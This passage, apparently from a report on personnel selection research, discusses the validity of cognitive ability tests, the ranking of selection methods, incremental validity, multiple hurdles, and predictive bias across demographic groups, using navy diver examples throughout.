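One proposed explanation is that work has changed. Factory jobs dominated the GATB studies, and factory supervisors mainly judged the quantity and quality of output. More people now work in teams, so ratings may also reflect cooperation and helping colleagues, which depend less on reasoning. Critics suspect instead that the newer studies are a skewed sample. By 2000 most researchers considered the value of ability tests settled, so later studies may have been published because they contradicted that view or promoted a new measure to use alongside ability tests.

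Some of the decline is older than that. The average observed correlation was .25 in the first GATB series and .21 in the second. A National Academy of Sciences committee compared the two and found no difference in study design or in the people tested that would explain the drop. The only notable change was an increase in the average study's size, from 75 people to 146.

Researchers have generally found that ability predicts performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. Cucina and Hayes point out that American work has become more complex, so validity should have risen, which makes the decline more puzzling. Either validity depends less on complexity than they believe, or something else has outweighed the increase in complexity, such as a change in what supervisors rate.

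Kulikowski also objects that .51 is the correlation for jobs of medium complexity, while .31 is for jobs of all levels. In the older GATB studies, the observed correlation was .28 for medium-complexity jobs and .25 for all jobs, or .36 and .32 after correction for unreliable ratings. He is right that the comparison was uneven, but judging from these studies, the mix of jobs explains only roughly .04 of the .20 difference.

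### Supervisors' ratings as the criterion

Nearly all these estimates measure how well a test predicts supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes consider this the main reason the estimates look low. They returned to data Hunter published in 1983 on hands-on tests, in which a worker does job tasks under observation. Ability correlated .49 with hands-on performance in 11 studies of 3,281 people, and .27 with supervisors' ratings in 12 studies of 3,605 people. Both figures are corrected for unreliability in the performance measure but not for range restriction.

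The observed correlations reported for a family of reasoning tests built on formal logic show a similar pattern: .46 with results in training, .46 with simulations of the work and .17 with supervisors' ratings. Ratings and work simulations correlated only about .20 with each other, or .35 after corrections, so a worker who does well in one can easily do poorly in the other.

These comparisons may favor ability tests somewhat. The work simulations were low-fidelity exercises that partly tested knowledge of procedures, so they may have rewarded the same skills as a reasoning test. Critics of hands-on tests usually object that they measure *maximum performance*, what people can do for a short time while someone watches. Ratings are closer to *typical performance*, which also depends on effort over months. Cucina and Hayes answer that people who know their results are only for research may not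 try their hardest. They add that in US Army research, personality predicted criteria based partly on hands-on tests better than it predicted ratings, which would be surprising if those criteria measured only skill.

A navy has reason to expect an ability test to predict better than the correlation of .31 suggests when the question is whether a diver can repair a valve under water, and less reason when the question is whether he will check his equipment properly every morning for three years.

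Researchers also disagree about how much error supervisors' ratings contain. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, a widely used 1996 source, put the agreement between two supervisors at .52. Sackett and colleagues mostly used .60. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) found .65 across 132 samples. Correcting the average observed correlation of .24 with these values gives validities of .33, .31 and .30.

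The 2024 analysis advises against using a single figure for agreement between supervisors, because they agreed less about managers (.57) than about other staff (.68). Correcting for their disagreement raises an observed correlation by about 32 percent for managers and 21 percent for others. Using one figure for everybody would hide part of any real advantage ability tests have in complex jobs.

### The revised ranking of selection methods

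Sackett and colleagues applied the same scrutiny to other methods and produced a new ranking, with structured interviews first. In a *structured interview*, interviewers ask every applicant the same planned questions and score the answers by set rules. *Biodata* are scored questionnaires about a person's past, and they are "empirically keyed" when the scoring gives weight to answers that were associated with good performance in earlier data. A *work sample* has the applicant perform part of the job, and an *assessment center* puts applicants through several simulated tasks in front of trained assessors.

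| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised average | Standard deviation across settings | Value exceeded in about 90 percent of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | .35 | .38 | .09 | .26 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| General mental ability tests | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
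| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .20 | .05 |
| Assessment centers | .37 | .29 | .09 | .17 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

If .22 replaced .31, general ability would fall to about twelfth in the full list of 25 methods. But the comparison would be uneven because most of the other estimates still rest on older studies, and nobody knows how many of them would also fall if they were based on newer ones.

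Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the ranking flawed and misleading. They mainly object that it corrects some methods for range restriction but not others, so a gap between two methods may reflect this difference in correction. For example, integrity tests had an average observed correlation of .18, compared with .24 for ability tests, but both have a corrected value of .31. Only the integrity studies supplied enough information to correct for range restriction.

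Bobko and colleagues also object to ranking selection methods and traits in the same list. An interview is a method that can assess reasoning, friendliness or knowledge of plumbing, whereas ability is a trait that a method might measure. Cucina and Hayes calculate that job knowledge tests correlate about .50 with ability, so an employer who switches to a job knowledge test is still partly selecting on ability.

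Bobko and colleagues propose an alternative, "considered estimation," which would treat range restriction the same way for every method, separate each method's results by the trait it measures, and show how much the answer changes under different assumptions. This would make the ranking fairer, but it would still need values of U that many studies never reported, so researchers would again disagree about where to get them.

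Kulikowski also objects that the estimate for structured interviews rests on 105 studies of 7,864 people, about a tenth as many people as the estimate for ability. In practice, a manager can buy a finished ability test, but someone has to write a structured interview for each job and train the interviewers.

The ranking is also less useful for selecting trainees. Job knowledge tests and work samples usually require applicants who already know the work, and the navy's would-be divers have yet to learn it. Interviewers could still use a structured interview to ask them how they had behaved under pressure elsewhere. For a role with long training, the higher correlations between ability and training results are another reason to keep an ability test, wherever it falls in a ranking based on supervisors' ratings.

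### Variation between settings

The averages hide large differences between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of ability tests has a standard deviation of .14 across settings, after allowing for chance and for differences in the reliability of ratings. If validities follow a bell curve, about 80 percent of them lie between .13 and .49. In the navy example, a test with a validity of .13 would give about 115 successful divers among 200 recruits, little better than the 100 from drawing lots. A validity of .49, close to the old estimate, would give about 155.

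The newer studies have a lower average and a slightly smaller standard deviation, .11, so about 80 percent of their validities lie between .08 and .36. Some of the spread in both sets may come from the measurements. If workers at one firm had a restricted range of test scores and workers at another did not, the two uncorrected correlations would differ even if the test worked equally well at both firms.

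An employer that cares more about avoiding a useless test than about a slightly higher average validity may rank the methods differently. Structured interviews have the highest average, but in a tenth of settings their validity falls below .18. For empirically keyed biodata, that figure is .26, the highest in the table. Structured interviews probably vary so much partly because some firms design them much more carefully than others, and an employer can control how carefully it designs its own. It has less control over an ability test's validity, which may depend on the job and on what supervisors notice.

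A local study of average size would do little to narrow the navy's estimate. With 146 people, the average in the later GATB series, an observed correlation of .24 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about .08 to .39. Correcting for a rating reliability of .60 changes the interval to .10 to .50, almost the same range the older studies gave.

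## Do several measures predict better than one?

A ranking of selection methods compares them one at a time, but few employers hire on a single measure. The navy could give would-be divers a reasoning test, a structured interview and a pool trial, and would then want to know how much each one adds to the others. *Incremental validity* is the predictive accuracy a measure adds to those already in use. It depends on how well the new measure predicts performance and how much it overlaps with the old ones.

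### What a second measure adds

The *multiple correlation*, R, is the correlation between performance and the best weighted sum of the predictors. For two predictors:

**R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)**

Here r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two measures and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. If a test of general ability has a validity of .31, a structured interview has a validity of .42, and the two correlate .30, then the numerator is .096 + .176 − .078, or .194, and the denominator is .91. R² is therefore .214, and R is .46.

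If the navy ranks applicants on the test alone, about 135 of its 200 recruits succeed. The number rises to about 147 if it uses the interview alone and 152 if it uses both. Adding the interview to the test therefore produces 17 more successful divers, while adding the test to the interview produces only 5 more. A measure's incremental validity, the gain from adding it, depends on what the employer already uses.

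The gain also depends on how valid ability tests are, which is disputed. In the table, the interview's validity stays at .42 and only the test's validity changes.

| Assumed validity of the ability test | Interview and test together | Gain over the interview alone |
|---|---|---|
| .22 | .43 | .01 |
| .31 | .46 | .04 |
| .40 | .51 | .09 |
| .51 | .58 | .16 |

In their 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter started with the ability test and considered which other measures were worth adding. They gave an ability test and an integrity test a combined validity of .65, which is the multiple correlation for two uncorrelated tests with validities of .51 and .41. With the revised validities of .31 for each test, the combined validity is only .44.

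The estimated validity of larger composites has fallen less under revision. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated the validity of every combination of five methods (ability tests, conscientiousness tests, biodata, structured interviews and integrity tests), from one method to all five. The average validity was .51 with the older validities and .47 with the revised ones.

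*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) extends this work to six methods by adding situational judgment tests, which ask applicants how they would handle problems at work. The matrix contains each method's correlation with job performance and with the other methods, so researchers can estimate the validity of combinations that no employer has tried. Leaving out the ability test generally had little or no effect on a combination's validity and substantially narrowed the gap in hiring rates between Black and White applicants.

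That result depends on the revised validity estimate of .31 for ability tests, so critics of that estimate have reason to dispute the result too. It also applies to employers that can use several other good methods. A navy that tests thousands of teenagers a month may not have enough interviewers to do so.

### General and specific abilities

Another way to add information is to measure more kinds of ability. Someone with average general ability may be unusually quick at reading a dial or picturing a rotated object. Psychologists disagree about whether measuring these *specific* or *narrow* abilities improves prediction once a person's general ability is known.

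Malcolm Ree and James Earles argued in 1991 that several measures predict hardly any better than one. Their study of US Air Force training, subtitled "Not much more than g" (g stands for general ability), used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the set of tests that American recruits take. They defined general ability as the weighted sum of the subtests that captures the most variation in scores, and found that the remaining variation added very little to the prediction of training results. Ree and Carretta reached the same conclusion in *Thirty years of research on general and specific abilities* (2022).

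In *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) reply that these studies tested the wrong abilities. The ASVAB concentrates on verbal and quantitative skills, which overlap so heavily with general ability that measuring them separately cannot add much to the general score. In one analysis, all but two of its subtests had loadings above .79 on the general factor, and the military later removed those two.

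Nye and colleagues pooled 896 correlations from 201 samples collected since 1990. General ability alone accounted for 4 percent of the variance in how well people did their core tasks and 12 percent of the variance in training performance. Adding six narrow abilities raised these figures to 20 and 45 percent. The corresponding correlations rose from about .20 to .45 for core tasks and from about .35 to .67 for training. These increases are far larger than earlier studies had found.

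The weights behind these figures are odd, however. Once the narrow abilities were in the equation, general ability had a weight of −.77 for task performance and −1.08 for training. Taken literally, these weights mean that if two workers had the same narrow abilities, the one with more general ability would do worse.

With two predictors, the best weight for the first is (r₁ − r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The weight is negative whenever r₁ is smaller than r₂ times r₁₂. In this meta-analysis, ratings of task performance correlated .23 with general ability and .33 with quantitative knowledge, and the two abilities correlated .85 with each other. Since .33 × .85 is .28, which is larger than .23, general ability gets a weight of −.18.

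When predictors overlap this much, small errors in the correlations can change the weights greatly. Errors are likely here because the correlations among abilities came largely from different samples than the correlations with performance. To address this, Nye and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that limits extreme weights. The weight for general ability then fell to about zero, while general knowledge and processing speed remained useful.

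They also tried defining general ability as whatever the six narrow abilities had in common. As the only predictor of training performance, it had a path coefficient of .57, equivalent to about 32 percent of the variance. The model with all the narrow abilities explained 37 percent. By this measure, most of the predictive power was general, and the short tests that employers use had captured too little of it. Whether the added predictive power is called general or narrow, an employer with a short verbal and mathematical test could gain from testing processing speed and visual skills as well.

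*Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2025) provides evidence that several measures may not predict better than one. It uses data from Project TALENT, which gave American high school students an unusually broad set of 59 ability tests in 1960, including tests of memory, visualization and clerical speed. Among the roughly 35,000 who later earned a degree and reported their college grades, general ability correlated .32 with grades when the researchers left out the tests of factual knowledge. Specific abilities generally added nothing to the prediction, apart from a modest contribution by a grammar test. Too narrow a range of tests cannot explain this result, but the use of college grades as the criterion might, since grades reward general learning more than most jobs do.

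Nye and colleagues compared each narrow ability with the main requirements of the job and did not find that these abilities mattered more in jobs that called for them. But *Cognitive Ability Testing in the Workplace* (Kato, Cheban-Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of General Aptitude Test Battery data in which a person's relative strength in one ability predicted performance beyond general ability, with an effect that depended on the job's demands. Having stronger verbal than quantitative ability could help in a verbal job and hurt in a quantitative one.

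### Attention tests for air traffic controllers

The US Navy has reason to look for better predictors. Of the 3,447 students in its air traffic control course from 2014 to 2022, only 41 percent passed without having to repeat any of it. The Navy had already screened them with the ASVAB and the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a score from the ASVAB's verbal and mathematical parts used to decide basic eligibility to enlist.

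Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*, tested whether measures of *attention control*, the ability to stay focused despite distractions, would help predict trainees' performance. In one task, red and blue rectangles appear on a screen for a quarter of a second. The student has to remember only those of one color and then judge whether one of them has changed orientation.

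The sample included 119 student controllers, but only 56 had all the scores needed for the main comparison. The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) alone had an absolute correlation of .29 with the number of setbacks. Adding three attention tests raised the multiple correlation to .40 and the share of variance explained from 8.4 to 15.6 percent, but this gain was not statistically significant (p = .24). In a sample of 56, three tests with no predictive value would add, on average, about 5 percentage points by chance.

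Attention tests significantly improved the prediction of who would fail the course (p = .013). With them, the equation classified 82.1 percent of students correctly, up from 76.8 percent, a difference of three students out of 56. About 24 percent of the whole sample failed, so predicting that everyone would pass would have been right about 76 percent of the time.

The paper reports that attention control uniquely explained 9.1 percent of the variance in setbacks, compared with 5.2 percent for the AFQT. This comparison favors the attention tests, because the Navy had selected the students partly on the AFQT, which narrowed the range of their AFQT scores. After correction for range restriction, the AFQT correlated .56 with setbacks and the rectangle task .47. The correction is probably too large, because it used the spread of scores among all young Americans. With the corrected figures, adding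 the attention tests to the AFQT raised the multiple correlation from .56 to .62, but the gain was still not significant (p = .14). Among 293 student pilots, the same researchers found only small, nonsignificant improvements in prediction.

Even a small real gain in validity could pay for itself, which is a reason to run a larger study. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an estimate that raising validity by .02 would prevent 15 failures among every 1,000 student controllers. At $100,000 per failure, the Navy would save $1.5 million.

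### School grades and admission tests

Universities have collected far more evidence on adding one measure to another. Cucina and colleagues cite a large study by Krista Mattern and Brian Patterson in which high school grades correlated .370 with first-year college grades and SAT scores correlated .367. The two together correlated .468, so each measure added about .10 to the correlation for the other alone.

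A gain that large requires the two measures to overlap only modestly. Working backward through the formula gives a correlation of about .24 between them. The correlation is low partly because school grades reflect steady work as well as ability. In earlier research by Cucina and others, grades correlated .32 to .40 with general ability and .32 with conscientiousness. Admission also lowers the correlation, because students with weaker grades usually needed high scores to get in, and vice versa.

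School grades tend to lose much of their predictive power at highly selective colleges, because nearly everyone admitted has close to the highest possible average and their grades differ little. Suppose that grades and test scores each correlate .50 with college performance among all applicants. If selection leaves a third of the original spread in grades and two thirds of the spread in test scores, the formula for direct restriction predicts correlations of about .19 and .36 among those admitted. Grade inflation has a similar effect, since it brings more students' averages close to the maximum.

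John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine reported in 2024 that, at several of the most selective private universities in the United States, students with an SAT score of 1600 had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher, on a scale of about 4, than students with a score of 1200. The difference in first-year averages between students with high school grade averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology restored its test requirement in 2022, saying that scores helped it judge whether applicants could handle its mathematics. Dartmouth College restored its own in February 2024 after a study by its faculty.

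A University of California faculty task force reported in early 2020 that test scores predicted first-year grades at the university better than high school grades did. The regents still voted that May to phase out the test requirement, largely out of concern for disadvantaged applicants. Kane distinguishes between interpreting a score and acting on it, and in those terms the regents could accept that the scores predicted grades but still reject their use in admissions.

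### Performance has more than one dimension

A second measure may look useless because the performance criterion leaves out what that measure predicts. A diver's skill, effort and obedience to safety rules are different things, and a single rating combines them in proportions nobody chose.

The US Army examined this in Project A, a research program that began in 1982. Its researchers tested about 4,000 soldiers in nine jobs and measured their performance with hands-on tasks, written tests, ratings and personnel records. They found five components of performance. The table gives the correlations, corrected for range restriction, that Jeffrey McHenry and his co-authors published in 1990.

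| Component of performance | General cognitive ability | Personality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical proficiency in the job | .63 | .26 | .63 |
| General soldiering skills | .65 | .25 | .66 |
| Effort and leadership | .31 | .33 | .42 |
| Personal discipline | .16 | .32 | .35 |
| Fitness and military bearing | .20 | .37 | .41 |

Adding personality questionnaires to an army's ability tests did not improve predictions of soldiers' technical proficiency, but it more than doubled the tests' validity for predicting discipline. However, these soldiers were already serving and answered the questionnaires for research. Applicants have more reason to present themselves as hardworking and calm.

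Civilian evidence shows a similar pattern. Nye and colleagues found that when performance was measured by records rather than ratings, general ability correlated .49 with training performance and .37 with task performance, but only −.21 with counterproductive behavior, such as theft or deliberate rule-breaking, and −.11 with lateness, absence and quitting. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) argues that validity depends on matching the predictor to the kind of performance it is meant to forecast.

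Typical and maximum performance can also differ widely. In 1988, Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared the two among supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the speed and accuracy that electronic registers recorded during ordinary work. To measure maximum performance, they asked the cashiers to do their best while checking out standard carts of groceries. The two measures correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the trial were often not the fastest during ordinary work.

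An ability test is a short trial in which most applicants do their best, so it is suited to predicting maximum performance. Predicting typical performance requires evidence of habits, such as school grades, past attendance or a record of finishing long tasks.

### Weights, formulas and judgment

Combining several measures requires deciding how much each one counts. Multiple regression finds the weights that best fit a given group, but those weights also reflect chance patterns in that group's data, so they predict less well in the next group. Statisticians call this loss *shrinkage*, and it is largest when the group is small and there are many measures.

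In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that simple weights often do nearly as well as the best weights. One simple method, *unit weights*, is to express every measure in standard deviations and add them with equal weight. For the navy's test and interview, the best weights are .20 and .36, which give a multiple correlation of .46. Equal weights give (.31 + .42) / √(2 + 2 × .30), or .45. Unit weights require some care in choosing the measures. If the interview had a validity of zero but still correlated .30 with the test, counting it equally would reduce the validity of the total from .31 to .19.

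Many selectors prefer to read the whole file and form an overall impression. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared such judgments with formulas in 25 samples from 17 studies. It included a comparison only if the experts had essentially the same information as the formula, and in many cases the experts had more.

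Formulas correlated .44 with job performance on average, and expert judgments correlated .28. At those values, the navy would get about 150 successful divers instead of 131. Formulas also did better for training (.31 against .16), promotion (.42 against .36) and college grades (.58 against .48). The two methods predicted other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, about equally well (.47 and .46). These figures allow for some shrinkage. With the strictest allowance for shrinkage, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts did not do better on either.

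Kuncel and colleagues think the main cause is inconsistency. An expert may give great weight to one applicant's work history and almost ignore another's. Research finds that these changes in weighting seldom improve accuracy, though they could reflect insight. A formula built from an expert's own past judgments usually predicts better than the expert does, because it applies the expert's average weights to every applicant.

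Experts are still useful for gathering the information. An interviewer can notice that a candidate understands a hazard and score the answer, and a formula can then combine that score with the others. Experts can also set the weights when there are too few past recruits for a regression. But the published comparisons mostly concern average performance and give little direct evidence about rare problems that would make someone unsafe.

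### When a good average hides a weakness

People with very different strengths can get the same compensatory score. Kato and colleagues describe a study that found five patterns of ability in ASVAB scores. People with similar general scores could have different patterns, and people with different patterns differed on measures of job performance.

Suppose the navy adds a pool exercise in which instructors flood each candidate's mask and score how calmly the candidate clears it. Two candidates have these results, in standard deviations from the average applicant:

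| Candidate | Reasoning test | Interview | Pool exercise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.8 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

A has the higher average score. Suppose that people who score below −1 on the pool exercise tend to hold their breath and bolt for the surface, which can rupture a diver's lungs. A's reasoning would not help then. The formula is wrong here because it gives the same credit for an improvement from −1.5 to −0.5 in the pool as for one from +0.5 to +1.5, although only the first may save a life.

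A minimum score on the pool exercise solves this. The navy would reject everyone below −1, about 16 percent of applicants if scores follow a bell curve, and rank the rest by their average score. Selectors call a set of such minimums *multiple hurdles*. The US Navy uses them for pilots, who need at least 4 on an academic rating and 5 on a flight aptitude rating, each on a nine-point scale. Each rating combines several scores, so an applicant can still make up for a weak score with a strong one within the same rating.

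How often an average hides such a weakness depends on which measures it includes. If all three of the navy's measures correlate .30 with each other and count equally, fewer than one in 200 recruits would score below −1 in the pool, because a score that low usually pulls the average below the cut-off. If the navy ranks people on only reasoning and the interview, about 11 in 200 would score that low in the pool.

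Hurdles make sense only where strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another, and that needs evidence. Cucina and colleagues tested the common idea that performance equals ability *times* motivation, which would mean that great ability helps little without effort. They found no such interaction in college grades, where the effects of ability and conscientiousness added together. A university that set a strict minimum on each would turn away students whose strength in one could have made up for weakness in the other.

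Each added hurdle also rejects more people. If three unrelated hurdles each exclude 16 percent of applicants, together they exclude 41 percent. Some of those applicants fall below a minimum only because they had a bad day.

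## Does the same score predict the same performance in every group?

A navy that admits every applicant who scores above 113 assumes that a given score predicts the same performance for everyone, which may be wrong for some groups. If women who score 115 dive better than men who score 115, a single prediction line underestimates the women's performance, and a navy with a single cut-off rejects women with better prospects than some of the men it admits. Psychologists call this kind of group difference *differential prediction* or *predictive bias*. Most of the research on it is American and concerns tests of cognitive ability, on which Black and Hispanic applicants score lower on average than White applicants.

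### Cleary's test

The usual method goes back to Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966), an Educational Testing Service study published as a journal article in 1968. She called a test biased for members of a group if it consistently predicts too high or too low a performance for them. She added that "unfair" fits best when the predictions are too low.

Cleary compared how SAT scores predicted grades for Black and White students at three racially integrated colleges. Most colleges kept no record of race, so at two of the three her judges sorted students by their identification photographs. At the two eastern colleges, the prediction lines did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, in the Southwest, a single line for both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

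Researchers now put both groups into one regression equation:

**Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG**

The regression equation is Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG, where Y is predicted performance, X is the test score, and G is 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other. For the first group, the last two terms are zero and the line is b₀ + b₁X. For the second group, the line is (b₀ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₃)X. So b₂ is the difference between the groups' intercepts and b₃ is the difference between their slopes. If adding the two terms with G does not improve the prediction, the same line can be used for both groups.

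When only the intercepts differ, the lines are parallel, and the error is the same at every score. A group is *overpredicted* if its members perform worse than the line in use predicts, and *underpredicted* if they perform better.

When the slopes differ, the error depends on the score. *Sensitivity and Fairness of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery* (Wise, Welsh and colleagues, 1992) describes a study of 100 Navy schools in which men's and women's slopes differed significantly in two. In those two schools, women's grades rose more steeply with scores than men's did, so the men's line predicted grades that were too high for women with low scores and too low for women with high scores. Chance alone would usually produce more than two such differences in 100 schools.

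### Averages, correlations and prediction lines

Two groups can have different average scores even when the same score predicts the same performance in both. For example, one group might average 100 and the other 85, while people with the same score dive equally well in either group. The cut-off will still exclude a larger share of the second group.

*Differential validity* means that the correlation between score and performance differs between groups. Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel distinguish it from differential prediction in *Effects of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination on Differential Validity*, because either can occur without the other. A group whose scores vary less will have a lower correlation even when one regression line fits both groups equally well, just as range restriction lowers a correlation without changing the line. Conversely, both groups could have a correlation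 of .50 while one performed worse at every score.

The US military had to deal with this distinction in the 1990s, after the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the services' selection standards predicted classroom results notably less well for women and minority recruits. Some correlations did seem to support that conclusion. In one set of Air Force samples, the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) had an average correlation with training grades of .41 for White recruits and .20 for Black recruits.

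Wise and colleagues responded by comparing prediction lines for the military's technical composites, using results from 95,080 Black and 281,063 White recruits. The slopes were slightly steeper for White recruits than for Black recruits, and for women than for men, but the differences were too small to matter in practice. Wise and colleagues judged the composites fair, in the sense that people with the same score had similar average results. They also said the composites were a significantly greater barrier for women and Black recruits, whose average scores were lower.

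### Lower correlations for some groups

Berry, Clark and McClure (2011), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests*, pooled studies covering more than a million people. The average observed correlation between ability and performance was .33 for White people, .33 for Asian people, .30 for Hispanic people and .24 for Black people. The difference between Black and White samples varied widely by setting:

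| Setting | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | .34 | .30 | .04 |
| Civilian employment | .19 | .16 | .03 |
| Military | .34 | .17 | .17 |

These correlations come mostly from people whom an organization had already selected, and a single cut-off narrows the range of scores more in a lower-scoring group. In a 1979 example, Hunter and two co-authors assumed that a test correlates .50 with performance in both groups, that the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart, and that the employer accepts 40 percent of White applicants. The expected correlations among those hired are then .31 for White workers and .23 for Black workers, even though the test is equally valid for both groups.

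Roth, Le and colleagues, in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, found the same pattern in real applicant data. Among applicants for engineering assistant jobs in one state, selecting the top 60 percent would have reduced the standard deviation of scores to 44 percent of its original value for White applicants and 35 percent for Black applicants. In simulations, such differences were enough to explain the gaps in education and employment, but not the much larger gap in the military.

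Simulated selection on one test is simpler than most real selection, so Dahlke and colleagues used college records from 363,004 students at 107 institutions. They corrected each group's results separately for selection on several measures. Because students choose different courses, which makes their grade averages hard to compare, they also looked at grades within the same courses. After both corrections, SAT scores predicted first-year performance about as well for Black and Hispanic students as for White students, with no significant difference. A significant Black–White difference remained for performance over four years, and SAT scores predicted performance less well for Asian students than for White students over both periods.

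A lower correlation in one group makes selection less accurate for that group, because the score is a weaker guide to who will do well. The correlation does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

### Who is overpredicted?

The direction of the error depends on three quantities: the gap between the groups' average scores (dₓ), the gap between their average performance (d_y), and the validity of the test (r). If all three are in standard deviations of the higher-scoring group, that group's line predicts a performance gap of r times dₓ. The average member of the lower-scoring group is therefore overpredicted by:

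**d_y − r dₓ**

A negative result means underprediction. Suppose that two groups differ by .80 standard deviations on the test and .20 in performance:

| Validity | Predicted performance gap | Actual gap | Error for the lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| .22 | .18 | .20 | Overpredicted by .02 |
| .31 | .25 | .20 | Underpredicted by .05 |
| .51 | .41 | .20 | Underpredicted by .21 |

The argument over how well ability tests predict performance therefore affects the argument over bias. Other things being equal, someone who thinks the tests have higher validity should be more ready to conclude that they underpredict a group's performance.

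Most studies have found that test scores overpredict Black Americans' performance. In *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, Berry and Zhao (2015) combined meta-analytic estimates corrected for range restriction and other distortions. They found that ability tests typically overpredicted Black employees' job performance in both simple and complex jobs, whether or not the regression slopes differed between groups.

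The evidence on Hispanic applicants is less settled. Earlier studies generally found overprediction. Berry, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting predictive bias of cognitive ability tests against Hispanic American job applicants*, corrected the performance gap for indirect range restriction and found underprediction in most of the conditions they modeled, averaging .21 standard deviations.

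Berry then reached the opposite conclusion with Sackett and Zhang. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021) used 119 studies that each reported the test-score gap, the performance gap and the test's validity for the same workers. Tests overpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by .04 to .20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections. The earlier analysis had taken the three quantities from different samples and had used the validity for all groups combined instead of the validity for the majority group.

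Matched data are better evidence, because comparing a test gap from one set of jobs with a performance gap from another can suggest a bias that exists in neither. But the 119 studies used the General Aptitude Test Battery, mostly on current employees, and the analysis did not correct their test gap for range restriction. Oh and colleagues' objection to omitting that correction applies here too.

When a single prediction line is fitted to men and women together, women tend to earn higher college grades than their admission test scores predict. SAT scores also correlate more strongly with grades for women than for men. A 1984 study found that tests significantly underpredicted women's results in six Marine Corps courses, especially in courses for traditionally female jobs such as administrative clerk, but its samples were small.

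### How an unreliable test produces overprediction

Some overprediction would occur even if equally able people in both groups performed equally well. Suppose the navy's test has a reliability of .80, and one group averages 100 and the other 85, each with a standard deviation of 15. One applicant from each group scores 110.

A high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's true score is closer to the group's average than the observed score is. At a reliability of .80, the estimate is 80 percent as far from that average as the observed score. This gives 100 + .80 × 10 = 108 for the first applicant and 85 + .80 × 25 = 105 for the second. The 3-point difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. If one standard deviation of true score corresponds to half a standard deviation of performance, the second applicant should perform .10 standard deviations worse, despite having the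 same score.

Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, derive the general result. If the groups share the same true slope β and the same reliability r_xx, and nothing else that affects performance is related to the true scores, the difference in intercepts is:

**b₂ = β (1 − r_xx) (μ₁ − μ₀)**

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' average scores. With a true slope of .5, a reliability of .8 and a gap of one standard deviation, b₂ is .5 × .2 × (−1), or −.10. The first group's line overpredicts the second group's performance by .10 at every score, an error that would disappear if the test were perfectly reliable.

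In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce used this effect to question four decades of findings. They calculated how often the standard significance test would show a difference in intercepts when equally able people perform equally well. With realistic values, the test would show one in about 12 percent of studies with 250 people and 46 percent of studies with 1,500, instead of the intended 5 percent.

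They describe these results as false positives. But the rate rises with sample size because the lines for observed scores do differ, and larger studies detect the difference more often. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that equally able people in the two groups perform differently. The navy cannot see true scores, so the overprediction is real in its forecasts. It can reduce the problem by using a longer or more consistent test.

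Berry and Zhao designed their method to avoid the disputed significance test and still found overprediction. But they used operational validity, so some of that overprediction could come from the test's measurement error.

### Can studies detect different slopes?

Aguinis and colleagues argue that most studies were too small to test the long-standing textbook claim that the slope relating scores to performance rarely differs between groups. The typical validity study in leading journals had about 100 people, few of them from minorities.

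Even large studies can miss a difference in slopes between groups. In 1999, Maria Rotundo and Sackett found no such difference between 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers, for whom the observed validities were .15 and .10. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that a study like this had only a 10 percent chance of detecting the slope difference implied by those validities. Raising the chance to 80 percent would have required about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers, and much more reliable performance ratings. In a second comparison, the validities were .15 and .14, and the chance of detecting the difference was 5 percent, no higher than the false-alarm rate. Missing a difference of .01 is less worrying because few employers would care about it, although Aguinis and colleagues reply that small differences can affect many people when thousands apply.

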